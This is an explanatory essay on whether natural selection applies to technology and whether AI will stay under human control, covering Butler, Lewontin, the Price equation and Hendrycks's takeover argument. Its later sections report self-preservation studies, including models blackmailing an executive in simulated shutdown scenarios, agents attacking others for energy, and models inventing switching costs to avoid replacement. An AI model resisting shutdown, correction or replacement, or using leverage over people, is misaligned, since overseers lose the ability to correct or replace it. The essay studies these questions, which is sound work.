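# Evolutionary arguments about whether technology will stay under human control

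## The question and the four answers to it

Evolutionary arguments about technology use the theory of natural selection to predict whether people will stay in charge of the machines they make. These arguments are nearly as old as the theory, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate who ran a remote sheep station and later became a novelist.

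Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life alongside the animal and the vegetable. He traced them all back to the lever, in a line that ran up to the engines of the giant steamship Great Eastern. He thought watches had developed out of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Machines do not breed by themselves, so in Butler's account people breed them, keeping and copying the ones that serve them and letting the others die out. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does among machines what natural selection does among living things.

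Asa Gray, an American friend and colleague of Darwin, had made a similar comparison before Butler. Less than a year after *On the Origin of Species* came out, Gray asked readers to imagine boats that could breed. Owners would pick the best boats for each purpose, and in time one primitive boat would give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reprints the passage. Butler went further and asked where such a process ends. He thought people were giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves every day, and that humans would eventually become the inferior race and would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

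Butler thought it reasonable to suppose that machines would treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat the horses, dogs, cattle and sheep they depend on. Machines would depend on people just as heavily, for fuel, repairs and the making of new machines. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT open *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) with this sentence of Butler's and then build a mathematical model to test it. Butler wavered over how long the dependence would last. At one point in the letter, Butler writes that the birth of machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later concedes that machines may one day have reproductive organs of their own, because people would like nothing better than to supply them.

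The letter ends with a call for "war to the death" against every machine. Butler added that if readers thought this impossible, it only proved that their servitude had already begun. Commentators still disagree about whether he meant to support or criticise Darwin's theory.

Human control, in the sense that matters for these arguments, means that people decide which systems to build, copy, change and switch off, and that they can reverse those decisions. The requirement that decisions be reversible is Butler's point, and it makes his ending a usable test of control whether or not the ending is serious. A society that would starve without a machine cannot in practice scrap it, even if the law allows it to. Control is also different from welfare. A well-kept horse has a comfortable life but no say in whether it breeds. A government can wage a disastrous war and still have full control of its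 weapons throughout. Control also comes in degrees. Lo and Zhao write that people currently retain "considerable influence" over which AI systems companies deploy, fund and replicate, which is a more cautious phrase than "control".

### Natural selection and its three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, about wolves. Some wolves have longer legs than others and run faster. They catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and they leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too. After many generations most wolves have long legs, though no wolf tried to bring this about and nobody planned it. Darwin argued that the same process, repeated over many small steps, could turn a patch of light-sensitive tissue into an eye.

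The geneticist Richard Lewontin, in *The Units of Selection* (1970), stripped this reasoning down to what he called its "logical skeleton". Three things have to be true of a population:

1. Its members differ from one another (variation).
2. Offspring tend to resemble their parents (heredity).
3. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential fitness).

In 1970 Lewontin stated the heredity condition slightly differently, as a correlation between the fitness of parents and their offspring. The version above, in which offspring inherit traits, follows his later statements. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 passage that describes the three conditions as necessary and sufficient, so that any trait that meets them "may be expected to evolve".

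In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks uses web browsers to show evolution outside biology. Browsers differ in speed, security and features, and each release keeps much of the previous one's code. Users download some browsers far more than others, which is the equivalent of having more offspring. Chrome gained users with features such as tabs and pop-up blocking. Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible with newer websites, people abandoned it, and Microsoft retired it in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so that technology now also spreads through a competitor's browser.

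The three conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin stressed that they specify no mechanism of inheritance, and that cultural inheritance would satisfy them as well as genetic inheritance. Philosophers call such a process substrate-neutral because it depends on the pattern of copying and not on the material that does the copying, much as a sum has the same answer on paper and on an abacus. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described natural selection as an algorithm that runs wherever its minimal conditions hold.

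Lewontin had laboratory evidence for part of this. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had mixed strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with the ingredients and enzyme needed to copy them, without any cells. When they added a substance that interferes with copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0. At those rates, and with ingredients to spare, equal samples of the two would differ more than 1,400-fold after 41 minutes. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and neither gained on the other. The case also shows that selection does not need a struggle over scarce resources. Lewontin makes the same point with two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use, where the strain that divides faster still takes over.

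The conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them does not determine how fast a population will change or in which direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have described populations that meet all three conditions but do not change, because selection keeps several variants in balance.

### Fitness, merit and the breeder

Fitness in this theory means the rate at which a variant leaves copies of itself, regardless of whether it benefits anyone. The word's everyday meaning obscures this, as does the slogan "survival of the fittest", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Herbert Spencer in 1864. Lewontin, for example, counts cancer as natural selection among cells, in which one line of cells divides very rapidly and crowds out its normal neighbours. Those cells are the fittest in the body until they kill it. Hendrycks recalls that Microsoft propped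 up Internet Explorer for years by stopping users from removing it and by making some websites depend on it, which raised the browser's fitness without making it better.

Fitness also depends on the surroundings. Eric Drexler points out in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did but need people to manage them. A heavy milker leaves many descendants on a farm but would probably leave few in a forest.

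The cow is a product of artificial selection, in which people choose which individuals reproduce according to the traits they want. Darwin used breeding as a model for how selection works in nature. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and the breeder lets some dogs have more litters than others, so dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions and counts as natural selection in his broad sense. It differs from selection among wild wolves in that the breeder looks ahead. Selection is blind when no foresighted agent chooses which variants reproduce.

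Many technologies develop through a process somewhere between deliberate breeding and natural selection. *Machine Evolution*, an essay on the parallels between organisms and machines, treats the smartphone as a product of artificial selection, in which buyers preferred touchscreens to keypads and manufacturers dropped the keypads. But hardly any buyers intended to eliminate keypads. Each was choosing one phone, and the combined effect of millions of these choices was that keypads disappeared. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether a market like this is more like a careful breeder or closer to blind selection.

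### Four answers

Most of the arguments since Butler can be sorted by how they answer two questions: does evolution by natural selection apply to technology, and will people keep control of it?

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun answer no to the first and yes to the second. They argue that animals have a survival instinct, and some an urge to dominate, because natural selection favored those traits. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence comes without such drives and can serve whatever goals people set.

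Others agree that evolution does not apply, or do not rely on it, but still think people could lose control. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that copying and competition are not enough to produce evolution. He adds that tiny self-copying machines could replicate so exactly that selection would have almost no variation to act on, yet they could still "eat the whole Earth". For AI, the usual non-evolutionary argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that survival and resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents will tend to seek them. Boudry and Friederich attribute this argument to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and note that it would hold even for systems with no evolutionary history.

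A third group holds that evolution does apply and makes the outcome smooth, because people and their tools change together in small steps and no separate race of machines forms to take over. Butler was also an early proponent of this view. By 1865 he had come to see machines as extra human limbs preserved by natural selection. He did not discuss control explicitly, but this suggests that machines would not become rivals to people.

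The fourth answer, from Hendrycks, is close to Butler's of 1863, but without the expectation that the machines will treat people kindly. Hendrycks argues that evolution applies to AI and favours the machines. Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt whichever systems work best for them. The systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. People would then lose influence over what later systems are like.

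Not everyone gives one of these four answers. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, but they regard today's systems as domesticated. By this they mean that people control the systems' reproduction, not that the systems are tame or safe. They find this control reassuring, but they would expect grave danger, much as Hendrycks does, if AI systems went feral and reproduced without human supervision. Drexler also likens AI development to animal breeding, but he sees the danger in systems that become so good at pleasing people that they wear down human judgment.

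The dispute continues. In 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about evolvable AI, meaning systems that can replicate with heritable variation and so undergo selection, and they disputed the domestication argument. Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal, the three answered, and he continued the exchange in *What Does AI Want?*. Boudry still thinks they misread the present situation, in which he says AI systems have been under "total domestication for their entire existence". They disagree less about policy, since Boudry endorses their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

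## Whether technology meets the conditions for natural selection

Lewontin's three conditions work as a yes-or-no test, and a population can pass it and still hardly change. To work out how much of a change is due to selection, biologists use a formula that George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970. The Price equation splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in transmission:

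w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- z is the value of the trait in one parent, and z̄ is its average over all parents.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average between the parents and their offspring.
- w is a parent's fitness, counted here as the number of copies it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. This is the selection term.
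- Δz is the difference between a parent and its own offspring. E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz over all parents, so parents with many offspring count for more. This is the transmission term.

The equation follows from the definitions of these quantities and holds for any population. Some critics think this makes it empty, like a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, replies that a child learning football needs to be told exactly that. Gardner values the equation as a definition of selection and agrees that it predicts nothing by itself. A prediction would also need a model of how the particular population works, with its own assumptions.

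### A worked example

Suppose that half of a population of AI agents works under loose rules and half under strict rules. In each cycle, users make an average of 1.1 copies of each loose agent and 1.0 of each strict one, and the copies replace the originals. Let w be an agent's fitness, the number of copies made of it in a cycle, and let z be 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one. The average of z is then the loose share, 0.5, and average fitness is 1.05. The average of w times z is 0.55, because it is 1.1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. The covariance is therefore 0.55 − (1.05 × 0.5) = 0.025. If the copies are faithful, the transmission term is zero. Dividing 0.025 by 1.05 gives a rise of 0.024, which takes the loose share from 50% to 52.4%. After ten cycles it is about 72%, although the number of strict agents has not changed.

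If developers now retrain 5% of the new loose copies in each cycle to follow the strict rules, the selection term in the first cycle is still 0.025, but the transmission term is −0.0275, and the loose share falls to 49.8%. It keeps falling toward 45%, where the two terms cancel out. If developers retrain more than one in eleven of the new loose copies (9.1%), the loose agents die out despite their 10% advantage in copying. This works only if developers can tell which copies are loose.

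In human culture the transmission term is often larger than the selection term. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five members of the previous generation. In the first version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they picked teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with simpler ones. In the third, they preferred teachers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. The graphs of the three declines in complexity look almost identical, although selection favoured simple songs in the first version, was absent in the second and worked against simple songs in the third.

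Geneticists can usually infer selection from a steady trend, because mutations are random with respect to their usefulness and so the transmission term averages about zero. In technology, that term may not be close to zero. If AI models became steadily more flattering, for example, users might have abandoned the blunt ones, or developers might have made each model a little more flattering than the last.

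### Why corporations and nanodevices may not evolve

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to "trying to get rid of gravitation". Metzger thinks selection pressure will exist as long as resources are limited and competing actors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky quotes this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* and asks how much pressure there will be.

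Corporations seem to fit Metzger's description, since they compete, go bankrupt and sometimes spin off new companies. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied when a subsidiary splits off. If companies have little in common with their great-great-grandparents, the effects of any selection more than four generations back are lost. Cells, by contrast, copy DNA with about one error per hundred million letters per generation. That is accurate enough for a gene with a 3% advantage to spread through a population over 768 generations, and for a second gene that depends on the first to arise afterwards. Even with that advantage, a new gene has only about a 6% chance of spreading, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. Rarity would also slow the loose agents in the example, which would need about 121 cycles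 to grow from one in 100,000 to half the population.

Bankruptcy weeds out incompetent companies, so the survivors should be better run than the average company ever founded. Yudkowsky compares this with the survival of stars. Stars that burn out early are less likely to be visible tonight, but long-lived stars do not pass on their longevity to new ones, so nobody expects stars to develop intricate machinery for burning longer. The intricate features of companies come mostly from the people who design them and very little from bankruptcy.

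Self-copying nanodevices, hypothetical machines built atom by atom, would have the opposite problem, because their copying could be too accurate for natural selection to work. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt the copying instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles all of them. Errors would then produce no working variants for selection to favour. Yudkowsky also imagines a heritable assembly fault that escapes the encryption and lets a device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. A device weighing a trillionth of a gram would reach the mass of the Earth after about 130 doublings, by which time the faster line would have gained only about one part in a million on the others. There would then be no material left to build with, and so hardly any further generations unless devices kept dying and freeing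 some up.

According to Yudkowsky, cumulative adaptation needs faithful copying over long stretches, new variation, large differences in reproduction that correlate with the trait, and many generations. Selection needs these conditions to build something as complicated as an eye. Metzger's conditions are much weaker and are roughly enough for selection to occur.

One reader of the essay objected that a dangerous change can be simple. Suppose each nanodevice has a separate circuit that stops it from copying, and an error breaks that circuit in one device. Its descendants never stop copying, and a single step of selection is enough for them to take over. Encryption could prevent this, but only if the designers applied it to that circuit. The objection matters for human control because a machine can lose an off switch far more easily than it can evolve a complex feature such as an eye.

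### The case that AI qualifies

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets each of Lewontin's conditions. He expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI agents, which favors many different agents over one dominant system. Developers also have a reason to keep some variety, since a group of differing models tends to give more accurate answers than any one of them. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation "is not naturally present in modern AI systems", many of which are monolithic models that cannot generate any. That is true of a model left alone, but people create plenty of variation when they adapt models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One IBM model had 146 recorded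 descendants, in a family spanning five generations.

Hendrycks calls the heredity condition "retention" and argues that it requires only resemblance between one version and the next, not literal reproduction. Developers who train a model from scratch still reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments, and companies imitate their rivals' products. The Price equation can describe all these forms of inheritance. In Nettle's example, each singer has five teachers and no biological parents, but the equation still applies because it is clear who learned from whom.

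Hendrycks answers the objection that AI changes too fast for heredity to matter by arguing that successive versions still resemble each other, so evolution is just running quickly. This meets Lewontin's condition for heredity but not Yudkowsky's, which requires resemblance across many generations. For example, if each version kept 90% of its predecessor's distinctive traits, 35% of the first version's would remain after ten versions and about 0.5% after fifty.

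Differential fitness is the easiest condition to grant, because people use and copy some systems far more than others. Hendrycks includes imitation, such as competitors copying TikTok's short video clips. He also expects AI systems that edit their own code to go through many generations in minutes, which would remove the shortage of generations that Yudkowsky found in corporations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an early example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. This process meets all three conditions within an experiment that people set up.

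### Where AI sits in Darwinian space

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that populations can be more or less Darwinian, and that one can place them in a space with several dimensions. In one corner are the paradigm cases, where selection can produce new and complex structures. Marginal cases lie far from that corner. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a review of the book, lists five of the dimensions:

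- how faithfully offspring inherit traits;
- how much variation there is;
- how strongly members of the population compete;
- how smoothly fitness changes when traits change a little;
- how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics and not on accidents such as lightning.

Boudry and Friederich use this framework against Hendrycks, arguing that AI differs from the paradigm cases on several dimensions.

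**Copying fidelity.** Computers can copy a model's weights, the numbers set by training, without a single error. Perfect copying produces no new variants, so selection can only change the shares of those that already exist. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases of natural selection because they multiply without mutating. New variants appear when someone retrains a model or builds its successor, but fidelity then drops sharply. If fidelity is very low, useful traits disappear faster than selection can spread them, which biologists call an error catastrophe. On Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model had a different licence from its parent in 15% of cases and a different listed task, such as translation or text generation, in 23%. These percentages come from developers' labels, however, and the models' abilities and habits may be passed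 on more faithfully.

Organisms mostly change by small variations, whereas engineers can replace a whole design at once. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, worked out how large steps change the theory. In the standard biological model without mutation, average fitness never falls, because each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average (Fisher's fundamental theorem). Harris replaces small, reversible mutations with an endlessly branching tree, in which each AI program designs its successors and no program ever recurs. People decide only how much computing power each program gets.

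In this model, fitness can fall forever, because a program may design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. To prove that fitness approaches the highest reachable level, Harris has to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants identical to itself. Faithful copying, which Yudkowsky also required, therefore matters even for machines that redesign themselves.

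**Borrowing between lineages.** In the paradigm cases of natural selection, traits pass only from parents to offspring, and the lines of descent form a tree with separate branches. AI developers take ideas from everywhere. Boudry and Friederich argue that this tangles the branches and that natural selection "loses traction" as a result. Borrowing does not rule out selection altogether, since bacteria often take up genes from unrelated bacteria and still evolve. But it loosens the link between a trait's success and its owner's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* points out that when individuals learn from others besides their parents, a trait can spread even though it lowers the fitness of those who have it. Similarly, a product can fail commercially while every competitor adopts its best feature. Developers on Hugging Face can also merge models, which gives the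 new model more than one parent, but Laufer and colleagues found merging considerably rarer than other kinds of descent.

Variation in technology is directed, unlike biological mutation, because engineers change a model for a reason. In the Hugging Face data, Laufer and colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so the finding suggests that developers working separately tend to change models in the same ways. When a model's listed task changed, 95% of the changes went in one direction along a single ordering of tasks.

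Godfrey-Smith thought that once people combine too many sources of information and handle them too intelligently, the Darwinian phenomenon "will vanish". Adaptation can still speed up. Lo and Zhao compared three kinds of population after a change in the environment. The first relied on selection among fixed behaviours and could take arbitrarily long to adapt if the best behaviour was rare at the start. The second could also pass on what its members learned, which removed the long wait. In the third, agents generated several variants of themselves and kept the best, and this population adapted fastest as long as learning was effective enough. But when the agents judged their variants by a faulty standard, a wider search only brought them to the wrong behaviour sooner. AI development can therefore be less Darwinian than the evolution of wolves, yet change faster and be no safer.

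The evidence on the other dimensions is mixed. AI developers compete strongly, but a product's success often depends on its owner's power over distribution, as Internet Explorer's did for years. Godfrey-Smith argues that Darwinian models fit culture less well as power relations become more unequal. A review of *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* illustrates this with songs and books, whose success depends partly on their publishers.

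O'Connor doubts that a single number can capture a population's position on any of these dimensions. A fitness landscape that is half flat and half jagged could get the same average score for smoothness as one that is moderately smooth throughout, yet populations on the two landscapes would evolve differently. Similarly, running copies of one AI model are identical, but successive models resemble each other only loosely, so an average score for copying fidelity would describe neither case.

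### Selection on what engineers do not track

A further argument is that selection acts on every difference that affects copying, including differences that engineers did not introduce and nobody has noticed. The argument concerns a future AI that maintains itself without people, including its software and the factories that make its chips. Its parts would wear out and need replacing, and any variant of code or hardware that happened to be copied or used as a replacement more often would become more common, whatever else it did. Engineers, or the AI itself, could repair a flipped bit by checking it against a stored copy, but a system that keeps learning in a changing world has no stored copy of correct behaviour to check against.

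An analogy is the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cats. A cat that eats such a rat becomes the parasite's next host. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but does not detect what is happening to it.

Critics answer that a capable system could store many copies of its goals and use them to correct any drift. They also ask how long selection would take. Some of the countless variants in such a system would almost certainly have an advantage, but it could be too small to make a visible difference before the Sun dies. The argument shows that there would be some selection, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of how much.

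Untracked change is already visible in today's AI models, though it may not be selection. Laufer and colleagues found that an adapted model's documentation is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of adapted models have documentation marked as automatically generated. Probably nobody set out to make the documentation worse. But these are differences between parent and offspring, so they belong in the transmission term of the Price equation. Showing selection would require evidence that poorly documented models leave more descendants than well-documented ones.

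Meeting Lewontin's minimal conditions does not determine which trait spreads. In the worked example, suppose instead that customers come to distrust agents that bend the rules, so that strict agents leave 1.1 copies per cycle and loose ones 1.0. The variation, the faithful copying and the 10% gap in fitness are the same as before, so the conditions hold equally well, but after ten cycles about 72% of the agents are strict. The outcome depends on what makes people copy one agent more than another, and on what developers change between copies.

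## The argument that machines did not evolve and so have no drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun are among several scientists who argue that machines will have no urge to survive or dominate. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The drives to survive and to dominate come from natural selection.
2. People design AI systems, so natural selection has not shaped them.
3. AI systems therefore lack these drives unless someone builds them in.

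A defender of the argument can accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, provided that the traits that spread are ones customers like and not ones that help a system survive. The argument is weakest in its first premise, which must mean that a drive to dominate comes *only* from natural selection or deliberate design. If a system could also acquire that drive as a by-product of its training, of imitating people or of pursuing some other goal, the fact that it did not evolve would prove little.

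### Four versions of the argument

In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun argue that people associate intelligence with the urge to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and offspring. They point out that female Asian elephants, which are also clever, live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. They conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The elephants suggest that a clever animal need not be domineering. But female elephants still flee from danger, so the comparison doesn't show that intelligence can exist without a survival instinct. A machine that successfully resisted its own shutdown would be out of human control even if it had no wish to dominate anyone.

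The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal and does not supply the goal itself. He says humans combine reasoning with a taste for beating rivals because natural selection is competitive. A designed system "could just as easily" resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. This shows that a clever, self-sacrificing machine is possible, but not that it is likely. If goals are independent of intelligence, a clever machine could equally well have a harmful goal.

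Drexler (2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. Evolution tests whole organisms, and one that dies young passes nothing on, so an animal's abilities exist because they served survival and reproduction. Developers instead select parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform tasks, not for the system's own persistence. Training a system to win a game, for example, does not train it to want to play. Even a failed intermediate version of a model is useful, because it shows how to adjust the next one. Developers can also start a model only when they need it, or let many copies share what each has learned, without any single copy having to last.

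Drexler accepts that AI systems may still act to preserve themselves because of how people train or use them, for example through reinforcement learning (training by reward) or commercial pressure. Drexler thinks developers can correct such behaviour, but would find it much harder to remove a drive that organised everything else, as survival does in animals. In the January 2026 revision of *The Resource Frame*, Drexler adds that pessimists bear a greater burden of proof, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while Drexler has only to show that some designs do not. This is a fair argument about what is possible, but people could still lose control if somebody built a dangerous system when a safe design existed.

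Boudry argues that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which hold in every context and include a deep impulse to preserve themselves, and the narrow targets of digital systems, which apply only to the task at hand. He holds that real interests require a feedback loop of reproduction. A moth whose wings mislead predators understands nothing, but its genes become more common when the trick works. A chatbot's future, Boudry writes, does not depend on whether it deceives anyone, so it only appears to deceive, much as a chatbot that professes love only appears to be romantic. His claim about the chatbot's future goes too far if users give high ratings to flattering falsehoods and developers then train the next model on those ratings.

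The four versions of the argument differ most over where a machine's drive to dominate could come from. Zador and LeCun, like Pinker, consider only the goals that people deliberately give a machine. Boudry adds natural selection in the wild over millions of generations. Drexler allows that such a drive could arise in several ways through ordinary training and use, which makes his version the hardest to refute but the least reassuring.

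### Survival as a means to an end

A system can resist shutdown without fearing death. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) recounts another reason, instrumental convergence, which Omohundro set out in 2008. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead."

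Suppose a robot's only goal is that its owner gets coffee. It estimates a 90% chance of this if it keeps running and a 20% chance if someone switches it off, since the owner might get up and make some. Blocking the switch raises the chance by 70 percentage points, so the robot has a reason to do it even without a survival instinct. Now suppose that a better robot, with a 95% chance of success, would take over if the first were switched off. Blocking the switch would then lower the chance by 5 points, so the first robot should let itself be replaced. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts that a system will defend its goal, and will defend itself only as far as that serves the goal. Animals, by contrast, usually struggle to stay alive even when a rival would raise more offspring.

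Migliarini and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof by Alex Turner and colleagues about mathematical models of an agent that makes a series of choices. In these models, the best strategies tend to keep options open. An agent has many possible futures if it keeps running but only one if it is switched off, so for most goals the best future is one in which it keeps running.

A chess program did not evolve, but it will guard its queen in almost any position because a queen helps with nearly every plan for winning. This is an example of instrumental convergence. The program cannot win once the power is off, but it does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging the computer because its calculations cover only chess moves. To resist being shut down, a system needs more than skill in pursuing a goal. It also has to take its own shutdown into account and be able to do something about it. An AI agent that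 can run commands on a computer and reads a message about its own replacement may meet both conditions.

Drexler adds the condition that the system must act on a final goal and not merely reason about one. Drexler complains that many writers drop this condition and treat the thesis as true of anything intelligent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), reviewing the power-seeking argument in *Artificial Intelligence*, likewise present its conclusion as conditional on certain assumptions. Boudry calls the assumptions about how thinking leads to motivation "contested".

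Pinker rejects scenarios in which a machine pursues a goal too literally, such as an AI that floods a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. In Pinker's view, intelligence includes balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means, so a brilliant machine would not make such elementary blunders. This is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own distinction between being smart and wanting something, because a machine could be intelligent enough to work out what the speaker meant without having the goal of acting on it.

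An experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how shutdown resistance can arise without a survival drive. Researchers had reported that models sometimes resisted shutdown in a simulated task. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the model's reasoning in the same setting and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. When the team stated in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

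A reader of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* objected that as AI systems get smarter, they will recognise that many things people don't want them to do would help with their goals, and that preventing shutdown is only one example. The team found no survival instinct in the experiment, which supports Zador and LeCun. But the model still resisted shutdown, for the reason Russell gave, and preventing this required someone to foresee the conflict and write an instruction for it.

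### What models learn from human writing

Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019, before chatbots built on language models came into wide use. These models did not evolve, but they learn to predict text written by people, who did. People want to go on living and often seek power, so a model can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. Drexler calls this the "mimicry channel".

A model can learn to predict a behaviour without acquiring the motive behind it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), point out that a person can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. In their view, a model's kind words therefore don't prove that it is kind. By the same reasoning, a model's pleas for its life don't prove that it has a survival drive.

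In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested models from several developers by giving them harmless jobs at a fictional company, such as managing its email. In one scenario the emails suggested that the company would shut the model down and also revealed an executive's affair. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, each rate comes from 100 runs, and nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. Either a threat to the model or a conflict between its goals and the company's was enough to trigger harmful behaviour.

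Many models still chose blackmail when the company was replacing them only to get better performance, with no conflict over goals. Pursuit of an assigned goal is hard to square with this, since a better replacement would serve the goal at least as well, though some models did give goal-related reasons, such as distrust of the new system. The models may also have been role-playing. An affair, a threat and a compromising email are typical of a thriller, and a model that has learned to continue stories may produce the scene that usually comes next. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's caution that the researchers "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", whereas real workplaces usually offer other options.

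Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed AI agents on a grid where they used energy with every step and died when it ran out. The prompts described the world and the possible actions but did not tell the agents to survive. In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food, and each could share energy with the other or kill it and take its energy. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku agents never attacked, and they shared energy in 83.3% of trials under the original prompt.

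The effect of the word "game" suggests that the agents were acting out the kind of scene the prompt described, but the evidence is thin. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials under both prompts.

In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always obeyed when the route was safe but only a third of the time when it led through lethal poison. Three other models always obeyed, but on the poisoned route they got on average only about half as far as on the safe one, probably because the poison killed them. Agents that turned back may therefore have done so because obeying would not get them the treasure.

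Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models for self-preservation without relying on the models' accounts of their own motives. They gave each model 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model judged every scenario twice, once in the role of the current system and once as the proposed replacement. A model that considered only the merits would make the same recommendation both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured whichever system it was assigned to be.

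This rate exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and it did not depend on general ability. Models often invented switching costs when playing the current system, then dismissed them when playing the replacement. When asked for an outsider's opinion, they mostly agreed with what they had recommended as the replacement, so most of the bias came from the role of the current system. Claude's low rate may partly reflect excessive deference, because in a follow-up with real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including weaker ones.

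Migliarini and colleagues connect their results to instrumental convergence, but a system devoted to the company's interests would welcome a better successor, as the coffee robot should. Role-play fits the pattern better, because a line in the prompt determines which system the model treats as itself, and the model then argues for whichever system it was assigned. The wording of the prompt also makes a large difference. One version of Qwen3-30B, an open model, showed bias in 76.6% of scenarios. The rate fell to 67.9% when the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system, and to 32.1% when the prompt told the model to accept replacement. That supports Drexler's claim that learned patterns depend on context and can be changed, although even a direct instruction did not eliminate the bias.

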